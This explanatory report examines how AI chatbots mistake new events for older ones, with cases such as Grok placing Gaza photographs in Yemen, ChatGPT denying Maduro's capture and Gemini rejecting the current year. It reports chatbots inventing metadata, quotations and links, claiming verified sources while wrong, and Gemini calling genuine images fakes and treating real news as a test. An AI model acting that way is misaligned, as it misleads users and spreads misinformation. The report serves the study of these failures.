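# How AI models mistake new events for familiar past events

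## What does it mean for a model to mistake a new event for an old one?

In August 2025 users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, where a photograph of an emaciated girl came from, and Grok answered that it showed a seven-year-old in Yemen in October 2018. The girl was nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, and a photographer for the news agency AFP had taken the picture in Gaza City on August 2, 2025, according to Orsini and Mahieddine (2025), in *Grok, is that Gaza?*

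Anchoring on a past event is the error of identifying a new event as an earlier one that a model knows from its training. It differs from the anchoring bias in psychology, in which a first number sways a later estimate. The error requires a look-alike, an earlier, well-documented event that resembles the new one closely enough to be mistaken for it. The look-alike is often a real event. For example, Grok said that another Gaza photograph, of a girl begging for food, was taken among Yazidi refugees in Iraq in 2014. AAP FactCheck reported in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* that a Reuters photographer did photograph a Yazidi girl of similar age and features that year, but that none of the 2014 pictures matched the one from Gaza.

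### Memory, context and the cutoff

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust using a large body of text until the model predicts that text well. The weights hold whatever the model retains about the world, which researchers call parametric memory. Unlike an archive, they contain no collection of dated articles and no index of where each fact came from.

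Context is everything the model receives when it is used: the question, the conversation so far, documents, images and search results. Retrieval means fetching documents, usually by web search, and adding them to the context without changing the model's weights. Users never see some of the context. In many recent open models, the code that formats a user's message also inserts today's date into a hidden preamble. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, varied only that date in six models. On tasks whose answers do not depend on the date, switching between two dates in 2024–2026 turned a median 6.6% of test items from right to wrong or the reverse.

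A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing, and a post-cutoff event is one that happened later. The cutoff can be hard to date precisely. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a large set of models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. For Grok-4 the drop came in late 2024, which matches xAI's declared cutoff of November 2024, although the model's own answer was November 2023. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops almost two years apart. Grok-3's knowledge also ended in late 2024, so a photograph from August 2025 is post-cutoff for both Grok versions.

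Some developers now distinguish the date a model's training data ends from the date its reliable knowledge ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) defines the reliable cutoff as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of its training data in July 2025. The model may have learned only a little about events in between. A model can be released soon after its cutoff (Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026 with a cutoff of June 2026), but the time between its cutoff and the present keeps growing while people use it.

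A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes such models as mapping pictures or video frames and words into a shared space, so that a photograph and a sentence about it become comparable sets of numbers. This ability is now common, and every current model in Anthropic's *Models overview* accepts images. But a photograph seldom shows when it was taken. To work out the time and place, a model can use the photograph's resemblance to its training data, along with the caption, today's date and any search results.

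### Three kinds of conflict

Researchers call a disagreement between these sources a knowledge conflict. In their survey of work on large language models, *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds, using the example of which country has won the most football World Cups. Context can conflict with memory, as when the user suggests Argentina but the model's weights make Brazil the more likely answer. Context can conflict with context, as when one retrieved document names Germany and another names Brazil. Memory can also conflict with memory, so that the same model answers Brazil under one wording and Italy under another.

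Anchoring on a past event is mainly a conflict between a model's context and its memory. Xu and colleagues trace such conflicts to two causes. One is temporal misalignment, where the world has changed since training, so the context is right and the memory is out of date. The other is misinformation in the context, in which case the memory is right. A model that anchors on a past event is in the first situation but relies on its outdated memory instead of the context.

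The survey fits this case imperfectly, though, because it mostly concerns documents that contradict what the weights hold, and a photograph alone makes no explicit claim. If a user uploads the picture of Mariam Dawwas without a caption and the model runs no search, nothing in the context contradicts "Yemen, 2018", and the weights hold no record of the Gaza scene. This is closer to a gap, which the model fills with the nearest familiar event, than to a conflict. It becomes a conflict once a caption, a date or a news report enters the context. Training a model to give more weight to its context therefore helps only if the context contains such information.

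A model can also favor outdated information about a change that happened shortly before its training cutoff, since the training data may contain only a few reports of the change and many years of reports of the earlier situation. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new chief executive or head of state. Among the cases where a model could give the newer name when the question included a date, it still favored the older name in 4–10% when the question had no date, depending on the model. Starting the question with "As of" and a date produced the newer name in 61–81% of the cases where the model had favored the older one. This can't work for an event that happened entirely after the cutoff, because the weights contain no information about it.

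### Four errors that look alike

People who complain that a chatbot is "stuck in the past" may be describing any of four errors. Two of the examples below come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants.

- Naming an earlier event: a month after Portugal's election of May 2025, Microsoft's Copilot answered a question about who had won by describing the election of 2024, EBU and BBC report.
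- Denying the new event: hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026).
- Giving an outdated fact: in late May 2025 ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, five weeks after his death.
- Rejecting today's date: in April 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 put dates in 2025 down to a faulty clock on the user's machine, in an exchange that the user posted as *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*.

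A model anchors on a past event only when it names an earlier event in place of the new one. A model that denies the new event puts nothing in its place. An outdated fact concerns an ongoing state of affairs, such as who holds an office, and the model may never have been shown the new event. The distinction is not always clear. For example, one could class Copilot's Portuguese answer as an outdated fact, if Copilot simply had the wrong "latest election" and never mistook one vote for another. A photograph leaves less room for doubt, because the new event is in the context and the answer gives it the wrong name.

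A model can still give the wrong answer when the right information is in its context. Copilot also named Francis as the current pope in a reply that gave the date of his death.

Rejecting the current date can lead a model to make the other errors. If a model treats 2024 as the present, a report from 2025 looks like a mistake or an invention. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer recounts giving Gemini 3 nonfiction about recent events in AI to edit. The summary of the model's reasoning called it a "purely fictional scenario". In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another user reports that a Gemini coding agent gave made-up links as references and then explained why it took 2026 to be in the future.

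Stating the date in the prompt may fix only part of the problem. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's "current year" both by asking for it and by checking whether the model continued a phrase such as "In 2024 there" with "was" or with "is" or "will". A prompt that set a different year changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by the verb tense in only 1.7%.

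### Wrong answers with other causes

A model can also misdate a new photograph for reasons unrelated to memory. It may misread the picture. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) includes a scene in which a Gemini model mistook a lamp for a second gun. The model may also repeat a false post it found through a web search, or accept a wrong caption from the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

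It is very hard to tell from a single answer which of these happened. In July 2025, the Associated Press published photographs from Gaza of two-year-old Yazan Abu Ful, and Grok said they were from Yemen in 2016. Grok's memory of the Yemeni famine is an obvious possible cause. But EBU's *Fact-Check Dispatch* describes a campaign by pro-Israel accounts that made the same false claim about the same photographs, and Grok can search X, so it may have repeated those posts. DW's *Fact check* (2025) found that users also repeated Grok's answer.

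Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation, may also have contributed. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) reports that Adam Berry, a professor of data science, said Grok's inaccurate answers were difficult to explain but pointed to an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The user had asked only what year the images were from, beneath a post in which Senator Bernie Sanders presented them as evidence of starvation in Gaza. Grok contradicted that caption, so sycophancy toward it cannot be the reason.

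AFP asked Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, what caused the error about Mariam Dawwas. "We don't know exactly why they give this or that reply," he said of AI models.

Repeating a question sometimes helps narrow down the cause of an error. Two days after the capture of Maduro, researchers writing for CJR asked ChatGPT the same question again, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. They concluded that the error came from inconsistent decisions about when to search, not from stale data. That goes a little too far, because the model's weights were presumably just as stale on both days, and a search made up for it on one of them.

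It is also possible that the model never received the picture. From February 2026 Full Fact (2026), in *Full Fact analysis shows AI chatbots spouting misinformation*, a British fact-checking charity's report on its own trial, put questions about viral claims to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models, and identified 39 major errors in five months. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts in place of the image or video files. If so, some of the apparent misidentifications may be guesses about a link. (Google objected that the trial used out-of-date models through a channel for developers.)

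A model's answers can also be unstable. Zahran and colleagues found that moving the hidden date by a single day flipped a median 4.3% of test items. To isolate a cause, a researcher has to repeat the question many times and change one thing at a time, such as whether search is on, whether the caption is present, or whether the model is asked to describe the picture before dating it.

### When the old answer is the right one

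Grok was wrong to call the photograph of Mariam Dawwas an old one from Yemen, but the same answer can be correct for a recirculated image, which is an old picture that someone reposts as if it showed a new event. During an earlier phase of the Israel-Gaza war, posts showed a girl with a gunshot wound to the head and implied that she had been shot in that conflict. One of the posts drew more than 13,000 retweets. Full Fact's *Image of child shot in the head was taken in Yemen* established that the picture dated from 2020.

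In Full Fact's trial, chatbots mistook old footage for new and new footage for old. Three Gemini models and ChatGPT accepted footage of a September 2025 march in London as footage of the May 2026 march. Grok accepted a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as Tel Aviv under Iranian attack. One Gemini model made the opposite mistake, dismissing a video of a recent fire in Glasgow as footage from October 2024. We have a count of 39 errors but no total to compare it with, so we can't tell which kind of mistake is more common. But pushing models to trust the context more in general would have made the mistakes about the London march and the Saudi fire more likely.

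Xu and colleagues also argue that existing remedies fail because they do not distinguish stale memory from false context. In both cases the context contradicts the model's weights, but the model should accept the context only when its memory is stale. The solution is evidence of the picture's age and origin. DW found this evidence for the picture of the girl begging for food through a reverse image search, which led to the Associated Press's record of the date and place.

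An event can be real even when a picture of it is fake. After U.S. forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, photographs spread that appeared to show guards escorting him across an airfield. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* showed that they were fake. A chatbot was right to reject those photographs, but wrong if it also denied the capture.

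## What happened when chatbots were shown pictures of new events?

### Gaza, summer 2025

Grok placed the photograph of Mariam Dawwas in Yemen and identified her as another child, Amal Hussain, whose portrait The New York Times published in October 2018, during the Yemeni famine. When users objected, Grok replied that it based its answers on verified sources. Orsini and Mahieddine report that it eventually admitted the mistake, but again placed the photograph in Yemen when people asked the next day. Meanwhile X users accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation.

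The relapse is understandable because a correction typed into one conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so the next person who asks gets the uncorrected model. De Diesbach, the ethics researcher AFP consulted, similarly said that neither Grok's training data nor its fine-tuning had changed overnight.

Memory is the most likely cause here. Grok named a heavily publicised child of about the right age and condition. When AFP showed the picture to Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, it also answered Yemen, even though Mistral trains it partly on AFP's own articles. Le Chat doesn't run on Grok's system prompt, so the instruction about media bias that Adam Berry pointed to can't explain both answers. But Orsini and Mahieddine don't say whether Le Chat searched the web, where it could have found Grok's false answer, which was circulating widely by then.

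The photograph of the girl begging for food came from a set of 11 that Abdel Kareem Hana took for the Associated Press (AP) in Gaza City on July 26, 2025. Grok confidently identified the girl as a Yazidi refugee in Iraq in August 2014, but the details varied between replies. DW's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025) quotes a reply that placed her on a truck near Sinjar mountain on August 10. AAP FactCheck found another that gave the date as August 11 and credited the photograph to Rodi Said of Reuters. Said did photograph Yazidi refugees that year, but he did not take this picture. If Grok had found a copy of the photograph online, the date should have been the same in both replies. It looks more like the model pieced together a caption from what it had learned about 2014. One user had suggested the year by asking "is this picture from 2014", but another only asked Grok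 to identify the photo and got the same event.

Early on July 28, Grok corrected itself, giving the right photographer, date and city and citing AP's archives. About 30 hours later, it again stated that the girl was a Yazidi. So the evidence was available online, but only some of Grok's replies used it.

The cause is harder to judge for AP's photographs of two-year-old Yazan Abu Ful. Jehad Alshrafi took them on July 23 at a refugee camp in Gaza City, where the boy's family was living. Grok said they were taken in a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, in 2016, and DW found the same claim in its French replies. Grok also answered "Yemen, 2016" for a photograph that AFP's Omar al-Qattaa took in Gaza that July, and internet users then accused the newspaper Libération of manipulation for printing it. (This may be the same boy, since Belgian journalists quoted in Eurovision News Spotlight's *The Gaza hunger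 crisis* credit a picture of Yazan to al-Qattaa.) Memories of the Yemeni famine would explain these answers. Grok could instead have copied the online campaign that made the same claim about Yazan, but in many cases social media users were copying Grok. Atkinson traces the false claims on social media to Grok's replies, and DW describes users flooding Senator Sanders's post with Grok's answer after it appeared. Memory is therefore the likelier cause, although neither report rules out that Grok copied an earlier post.

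### Soldiers in Los Angeles, crowds in London and Boston

ChatGPT had already made a very similar mistake in June 2025. The San Francisco Chronicle published two photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors after President Trump sent them to Los Angeles, and Governor Gavin Newsom reposted them. An X user who wondered why the photographs were so grainy asked ChatGPT about them. It replied that they showed troops at Kabul airport during the evacuation of August 2021, according to *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025).

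ChatGPT backed this up with a title, "Afghanistan Evacuation", and with metadata that supposedly gave August 19 as the day the photograph was taken and August 22 as the day it appeared in a US military image archive. Lead Stories' *Photo of Sleeping Troops, Shared by Gavin Newsom, Do NOT Show Afghanistan* (2025) describes a search of the archive that found 78 pictures under that label from August 22, 2021, but neither of the Chronicle's photographs. So the metadata can't have come from the new photographs, and ChatGPT had matched them to a real set of old ones, though we can't tell whether it remembered that set or found it through a search.

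Grok also said the pictures were from Afghanistan in 2021. When a user pointed out that the Chronicle had obtained them, Grok changed the place but kept the year, answering that the troops were "probably" at the US Capitol. beSpacific's *AI Chatbots Are Making LA Protest Disinformation Worse* reproduces the exchange. Newspapers around the world had printed pictures of National Guard troops sleeping on the Capitol's floors that January. Grok could have copied its first answer from the screenshot of ChatGPT's, which was among the earliest replies to Newsom. But the screenshot didn't mention the Capitol, and the user was arguing that the pictures were from Los Angeles. I'd expect a model to answer with the Capitol only if it was falling back on other sleeping soldiers it knew about.

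On September 13, 2025, London's Metropolitan Police posted a video of officers with riot shields holding back a crowd at the "Unite the Kingdom" rally on Whitehall. A user asked whether Grok had "any idea when and where this footage is from", and Grok answered that it seemed to show an anti-lockdown protest in Trafalgar Square on September 26, 2020. The question was neutral and the police caption named the rally, so neither could have misled Grok. The video itself also contained evidence against the answer. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) matched a statue in the footage to one on Whitehall, about five minutes' walk from Trafalgar Square.

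Grok's mistake most plausibly came from its memory of the 2020 protest, although other X users were making the same claim and it isn't clear who made it first. Grok later acknowledged the mistake. Full Fact also notes that Grok had dated the footage correctly "plenty of times" in other replies, a kind of detail that such reports usually leave out.

A month later, posts on X accused the broadcaster MSNBC of passing off footage from 2017 as the "No Kings" rally in Boston on October 18, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the accusation. The footage was new, but Grok told users that it was old. PolitiFact, citing the BBC, reports that some of Grok's replies repeated a proposed "community note", a correction that X had not yet approved for display. The error in those replies came from text in Grok's context. But an AI program had written the note, and its links didn't support the 2017 date, so the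 error may still have begun in a model's memory. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI* (2025) reports that Grok was giving the right year two days after its wrong answers.

### Bondi Beach, December 2025

On December 14, 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them, and video of the struggle spread around the world. Grok called the video an old viral clip of a man climbing a palm tree, possibly to trim it, and said that a falling branch had damaged a parked car. *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack* (Silk, 2025) reports that X users attached a note calling the reply misleading.

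Grok made at least two more mistakes of this type. According to AFP, it identified another scene from the attack as footage of Cyclone Alfred, which had hit the Australian coast earlier that year, and changed its answer only when a second user pressed it to look again. It also misidentified al Ahmed in a picture as Guy Gilboa-Dalal, an Israeli whom Hamas had held hostage for more than 700 days.

All three answers replaced the new event with something older, but memory is a poor explanation for them. The palm-tree reply named no place, date or event. Eurovision News Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* gives a fuller version of the reply, which adds that searches had found no verified location or date. If Grok had recognised a particular earlier video, it could presumably have said more about it. More likely, it misread what was happening on the screen.

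The dates suggest that Grok's cyclone answer didn't come from memory. Alfred struck in 2025, after Grok 4's training cutoff, and xAI says Grok needs its search tools to know about anything later than its training data. At least one detail in the hostage answer must also have come from a search. Grok's post, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong*, mentions that Gilboa-Dalal came home in October 2025. The weights could contain his kidnapping in 2023 but not his release. Both inferences assume that X was running Grok 4 that day, which the news reports don't confirm.

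Grok also got the hero's name wrong that day, calling him "Edward Crabtree", a name that seems to have come from a fake news site. Eurovision News Spotlight found that someone had registered the site's address on the day of the shooting, so no model could have learned the name in training. Grok must have been taking in new material from the web or from X while it was getting the pictures wrong.

### Glasgow, March 2026

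In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. Someone posted footage of it on X with a caption about "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv. When a user asked about the video, Grok described it as firefighters tackling a fire in a Tel Aviv building (Full Fact, *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*, 2026).

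Grok's answer closely followed the caption and named no earlier fire, so its mistake can be explained without memory of a past event. Grok later apologised for misidentifying the video, but it had also repeatedly labelled a genuine photograph of the same fire as AI-generated.

Other chatbots made a different mistake with the same video by placing a new fire in the past. ChatGPT said it matched footage that the Israeli outlet N12 had posted on October 26, 2024, showing a residential fire on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv. This answer combined the false caption's city with an older date. Gemini 2.5 Pro also dated the video to October 2024. ChatGPT's answer may not be a case of anchoring, because Full Fact doesn't say whether the N12 footage exists, and ChatGPT may have received only a link to the post.

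Grok does not consistently rely on captions. It accepted a false caption on the Glasgow video but contradicted accurate ones from the Metropolitan Police and Senator Sanders.

### How often does this happen?

The cases above don't show how often chatbots make this mistake, because fact-checkers write about a chatbot's reply when it is wrong and people have started to share it, and nobody counted the correct replies. Most of the cases also involve Grok, which answers publicly under posts that can reach millions of people. The same mistake in a ChatGPT conversation usually stays private unless the user posts a screenshot, as happened with the Los Angeles photographs. Grok's share of the known cases is therefore weak evidence that it is worse than its competitors.

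Full Fact began a more systematic trial in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and put it to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked it again once the article was online. Of the 39 major errors, 33 occurred before publication and 6 after. A single error can involve several models, and the error rate is unknown because the total number of questions isn't given.

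Full Fact lists the errors without sorting them. Sorted by what went wrong, they look like this:

| Error | Number of 39 |
|---|---|
| Accepting a fake, edited or fictional picture as real | 19 |
| Giving a real picture the wrong place, date or event | 11 |
| Making a false claim about news or a document | 7 |
| Calling real footage AI-generated | 2 |

Only three of the 11 errors that misplaced a real picture include an answer naming an earlier event. One concerns the Glasgow fire. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a traffic jam in Armenia for the Burning Man festival in Nevada in September 2023. In the third, the same model mistook an Indian community event in Blackburn for the Handforth Parish Council meeting of December 2020, which became famous in Britain when a recording went viral.

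The Handforth answer is odd, because that meeting took place on Zoom and looks nothing like a community gathering. But posts had claimed that the Blackburn video showed a council meeting, and a model relying only on that claim could plausibly have answered Handforth. Answers like this one give some support to OpenAI's complaint that the prompts contained links instead of image files. When asked about an AI-generated picture of a political rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro described "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT described a car boot sale, so probably neither had processed the picture.

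Google's objection is less persuasive. The company said that Gemini's answers "consistently debunked" the claims when it retested them on the Gemini website, but it did this after Full Fact had got in touch, when Gemini could find the published fact-checks. Those fact-checks did help in the trial. For example, every model that had been wrong about a fake picture from a Ryanair flight corrected itself once the fact-check was out. But two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission after the fact-check was published.

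The best count of both right and wrong answers comes from a test by Columbia University's Tow Center, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. In summer 2025 the researchers gave seven chatbots ten genuine news photographs and asked for the place, date and source of each. Only 14 of 280 answers (5%) got the location, date and photographer all right. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter right. The standard was strict, because an answer with the right place and date still failed if it named the wrong photographer. The models did best on place and worst on photographer. All seven are now well over a year old, so the figure is a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026.

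The more lasting finding is that most of the chatbots wrote a description of the photograph and searched the web for those words. They did not use a reverse image search, which compares a picture's colours, shapes and textures with those of other pictures. One ChatGPT model mistook a kitchen wrecked by the Moroccan earthquake of September 2023 for one in Ukraine in the first weeks of the Russian invasion, because the description "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both.

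Grok could have mistaken Mariam Dawwas, the girl photographed in Gaza, for Amal Hussain because of web search results, without relying on its weights at all. A search for an emaciated girl in her mother's arms would probably return years of coverage of Yemen and, in the first few days after the photograph appeared, very little about Dawwas. The older event has more coverage in both search results and training data because people have had longer to write about it.

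The mistakes on one photograph do suggest that memory played a part. It showed Pope Leo XIV at the Vatican in May 2025, the month of his election. Most of the models recognised the Vatican but mistook Leo for Francis or, in some cases, Benedict XVI, and then used that identification to work out a wrong date. The researchers suspect the cause was the far larger number of pictures of the earlier popes, though they say they can't be sure. Grok made a mistake unrelated to familiarity when it placed the Valencia floods of October 2024 in Venice because a man in the picture was wearing a "Venice Beach" shirt.

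### Old pictures accepted as new

Chatbots and search tools also make the opposite error, accepting a recirculated image as a picture of the latest news. For *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), Full Fact ran stills from misleading videos it had already debunked through Google Lens, which looks for similar pictures online. Google sometimes puts an AI-written summary, called an overview, above the results. For at least ten of the clips, the overview either failed to identify the footage as fake or shared other false claims about it.

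In four cases the overview repeated the false claim that had been spreading with a real video:

- A crowded beach, apparently in Goa, became asylum seekers at Dover.
- A plane taking off from Heathrow in May 2024 became the Air India flight that crashed in June 2025.
- A burning mosque in Indonesia became one in Barcelona.
- A crowd waving Palestinian flags in December 2023 became mourners at the funeral of Pope Francis in April 2025.

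Memory can't explain the Air India and funeral answers, which mistook old footage for events of 2025. Google told Full Fact that the problem was in the visual search results, which included web pages and social media posts that paired the matching picture with a false story. The overviews then drew on those pages. This is plausible, since the overviews repeated claims that were circulating online. It also means that finding an exact copy of a picture isn't enough if the page around it is wrong. Most of the other failures involved scenes from a video game, for which the overviews often invented their own stories. For example, one overview described a still from a game as a SpaceX rocket launch.

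The London march of September 2025 was dated both too early and too late. Grok had dated police footage of it to 2020. Then in May 2026 people reposted a video of it as if it showed that month's march, which police estimated at 60,000 people, compared with 110,000 to 150,000 the previous September, according to Full Fact's *Video of 2025 Unite the Kingdom protest shared as last weekend’s march* (2026). All five models in the trial except Grok are listed as accepting the May 2026 date, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted it again after the fact-check had appeared.

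## Do models accept that events have happened since their training ended?

On July 13, 2024, a gunman opened fire on Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Five hours later, ChatGPT was still answering that there had been no assassination attempt. The Washington Post's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024) describes how several chatbots answered reporters' questions about that week's news. ChatGPT called rumors of an attempt misinformation, and Meta AI said it had no recent or credible information about one. Perplexity, which searches the web, said it had found "no reports of Trump or anyone else being shot", but gave accurate details of the incident in the same reply.

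Eight days after the shooting, President Biden withdrew from the election. In the first hour, almost every chatbot said he was still running or declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot reported the withdrawal almost immediately, and ChatGPT did an hour later. ChatGPT had also described the shooting correctly by the next day. No company retrains a model in an hour, so the corrections must have come from news added to the models' context.

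A chatbot that lacks recent news can decline to answer, warn that its information may be old, or deny that anything happened. The Post found examples of all three. None of these responses informs the user, but by denying the event, the chatbot also tells users who know about it that they are wrong.

### Maduro, January 2026

ChatGPT made the same kind of error 18 months later, after the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time on January 3, 2026, Wired asked Perplexity and the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes more of ChatGPT's denial, which said that Maduro was still in power and attributed the question to "a mix-up with real events", such as sanctions and criminal charges, that headlines and social media had exaggerated.

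That explanation comes close to anchoring on a past event, because ChatGPT treated a true report of something new as a garbled report of older things it knew about. But it never identified the raid as a particular earlier event, so the answer is still a denial.

Perplexity also rejected the premise, adding that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". CJR notes that this was technically accurate, although the rest of the reply implied that someone had misled the user. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it. The chatbots from Anthropic and Google did better, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. A Slashdot commenter reported that ChatGPT was also answering the question correctly by that afternoon, presumably after a web search.

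Some chatbots were still denying events more than a few hours after they happened. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), an April post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long argument with a chatbot over whether Maduro had been captured at all. In its 2026 trial, Full Fact asked Grok whether Keir Starmer had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK. Grok correctly answered no but invented a quotation from Mamdani. After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the quotation but wrongly claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor. A chatbot can apparently combine a new fact from the web with an outdated one in the same answer.

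### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In these cases the chatbot had only a question or its own search results to go on. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, gave Gemini 3 much more evidence. He had access to the model on November 17, 2025, a day before its release, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. BusinessGhana reports that Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results. Gemini accused him of trickery, called the material AI-generated and described supposed "dead giveaways" in the images as proof.

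Karpathy then noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, Gemini looked up the headlines he had given it, accepted the date and apologized.

If Karpathy's account is right, the "dead giveaways" were flaws that Gemini reported in genuine images to support a conclusion it had already reached about the date. This is one person's account of one conversation, though, and Karpathy did not reply when a reporter asked for more detail.

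Gemini's suspicion also had some basis, since anyone can fake a screenshot and a model without search can't check one. A search tool at least returns evidence that the user didn't choose, which may be why Gemini accepted the same headlines the second time.

### How the present becomes a hypothetical

A model with search results can still reject evidence that events have happened since its training ended. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, published by the blogger jefftk in February 2026, contains summaries of Gemini's reasoning about ordinary questions on the news. The search results mentioned J.D. Vance as vice president and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Gemini judged the results "almost certainly simulated" and treated them as a scenario written to test it. It counted the date in the prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence of a test.

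When the model was asked about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, its reasoning raised the possibility that the user wanted predictions, that the setting was fictional, or that the system clock was wrong. The reasoning then included a plan to answer as though the material were real. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so scoring only those would have missed the disbelief in the reasoning.

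One plausible reason that a model would take an account of recent events for fiction or a test, rather than conclude that time has passed, is its training data. If the data ends in 2024, it includes plenty of text about 2026, but nearly all of that text is forecasts, plans and fiction. A detailed account of 2026 in the past tense therefore resembles a story more than news. The data also contains many descriptions of AI models being tested in invented situations, so a test is another familiar explanation for strange material. No experiment has shown that this is the reason for Gemini's behavior.

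A commenter on jefftk's post suggested that the cause might instead be training against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page to take over a model that reads it. These attacks can involve convincing the model of odd things about its situation, so a model that has learned to resist them might also resist odd things that are true. This is also a guess, but a developer could test it by comparing versions of a model from before and after that training.

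The best measurements come from van Adrichem and colleagues, who compared the year a model gives as the current one with the year its verb tenses imply. The implied year comes from the large body of text a model is trained on first, while the stated year comes mostly from later training on example conversations. When the researchers moved every year in those conversations forward by 200, the small model OLMo2-1B gave the year as 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022. A split like this is consistent with Gemini's tendency to treat 2026 as the premise of an exercise.

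But the 1.7% success rate for changing the implied year through the prompt probably overstates the problem. The researchers tried every year from 1900 to 2250, while users mostly need a model to accept a date a few years after its cutoff. Of the eight target years they report in detail, only 2029 fits that description, and the prompt did shift the year implied by OLMo2-1B's verbs to exactly 2029. Larger models can also be more flexible across the whole range. The year implied by Qwen3.5-27B's verbs matched the target in 53% of cases.

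### Why a cutoff is not a sharp line

These errors are harder to study because a model may not know everything up to its published cutoff date and may know some things from after it. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users that answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a stated date may cover only the main body of training text. Developers collect user preferences later, and training on those can add some newer information to the model.

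In one example, researchers asked a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. The researchers then added one line to the system prompt, "Your knowledge cutoff is November 2023", and the model correctly answered that the two had met on November 15 at a summit in San Francisco. The governments did not announce the meeting until November 8, after the model's stated cutoff.

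Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have guessed, since the press was already discussing a possible visit in October. If its training data did cover the visit, then its first answer came from what it had learned about its own cutoff. Some denials of recent events may have the same origin, because a model that has learned to name a certain cutoff may also have learned to behave as if nothing happened after it.

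Companies also add new facts through system prompts. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app told a model with a November 2024 cutoff that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025. A tester who asked that model about the presidency could not have told whether its weights contained the answer. The only firm limit on what the weights can contain is the model's release date. The researchers suggest treating an event as unseen only if it happened at least a few months after the stated cutoff.

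Models can also favor outdated information about things that changed before their cutoff, as the tests on changes of office-holder showed. The likely reason is that training data covers the period just before the cutoff thinly. No study here counts articles month by month, but van Adrichem and colleagues found indirect evidence. They counted how often each year appeared after the word "In" in the training text of the OLMo2 models, which runs to December 2023. The most common year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second. They also compared the implied year with the cutoff in 13 models. The implied year was one or two years early in eight models, correct in four and a year late in one. An older method, which estimates a cutoff from how well a model predicts dated versions of Wikipedia text, gave too early a date for all 13 models, by as much as five years.

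### What happens to accuracy at the cutoff

One shortcut for testing how well models predict events, without waiting for the future, is to ask about past events and instruct the model to forget the outcome. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow that instruction, comparing their forecasts for events before and after their training cutoff.

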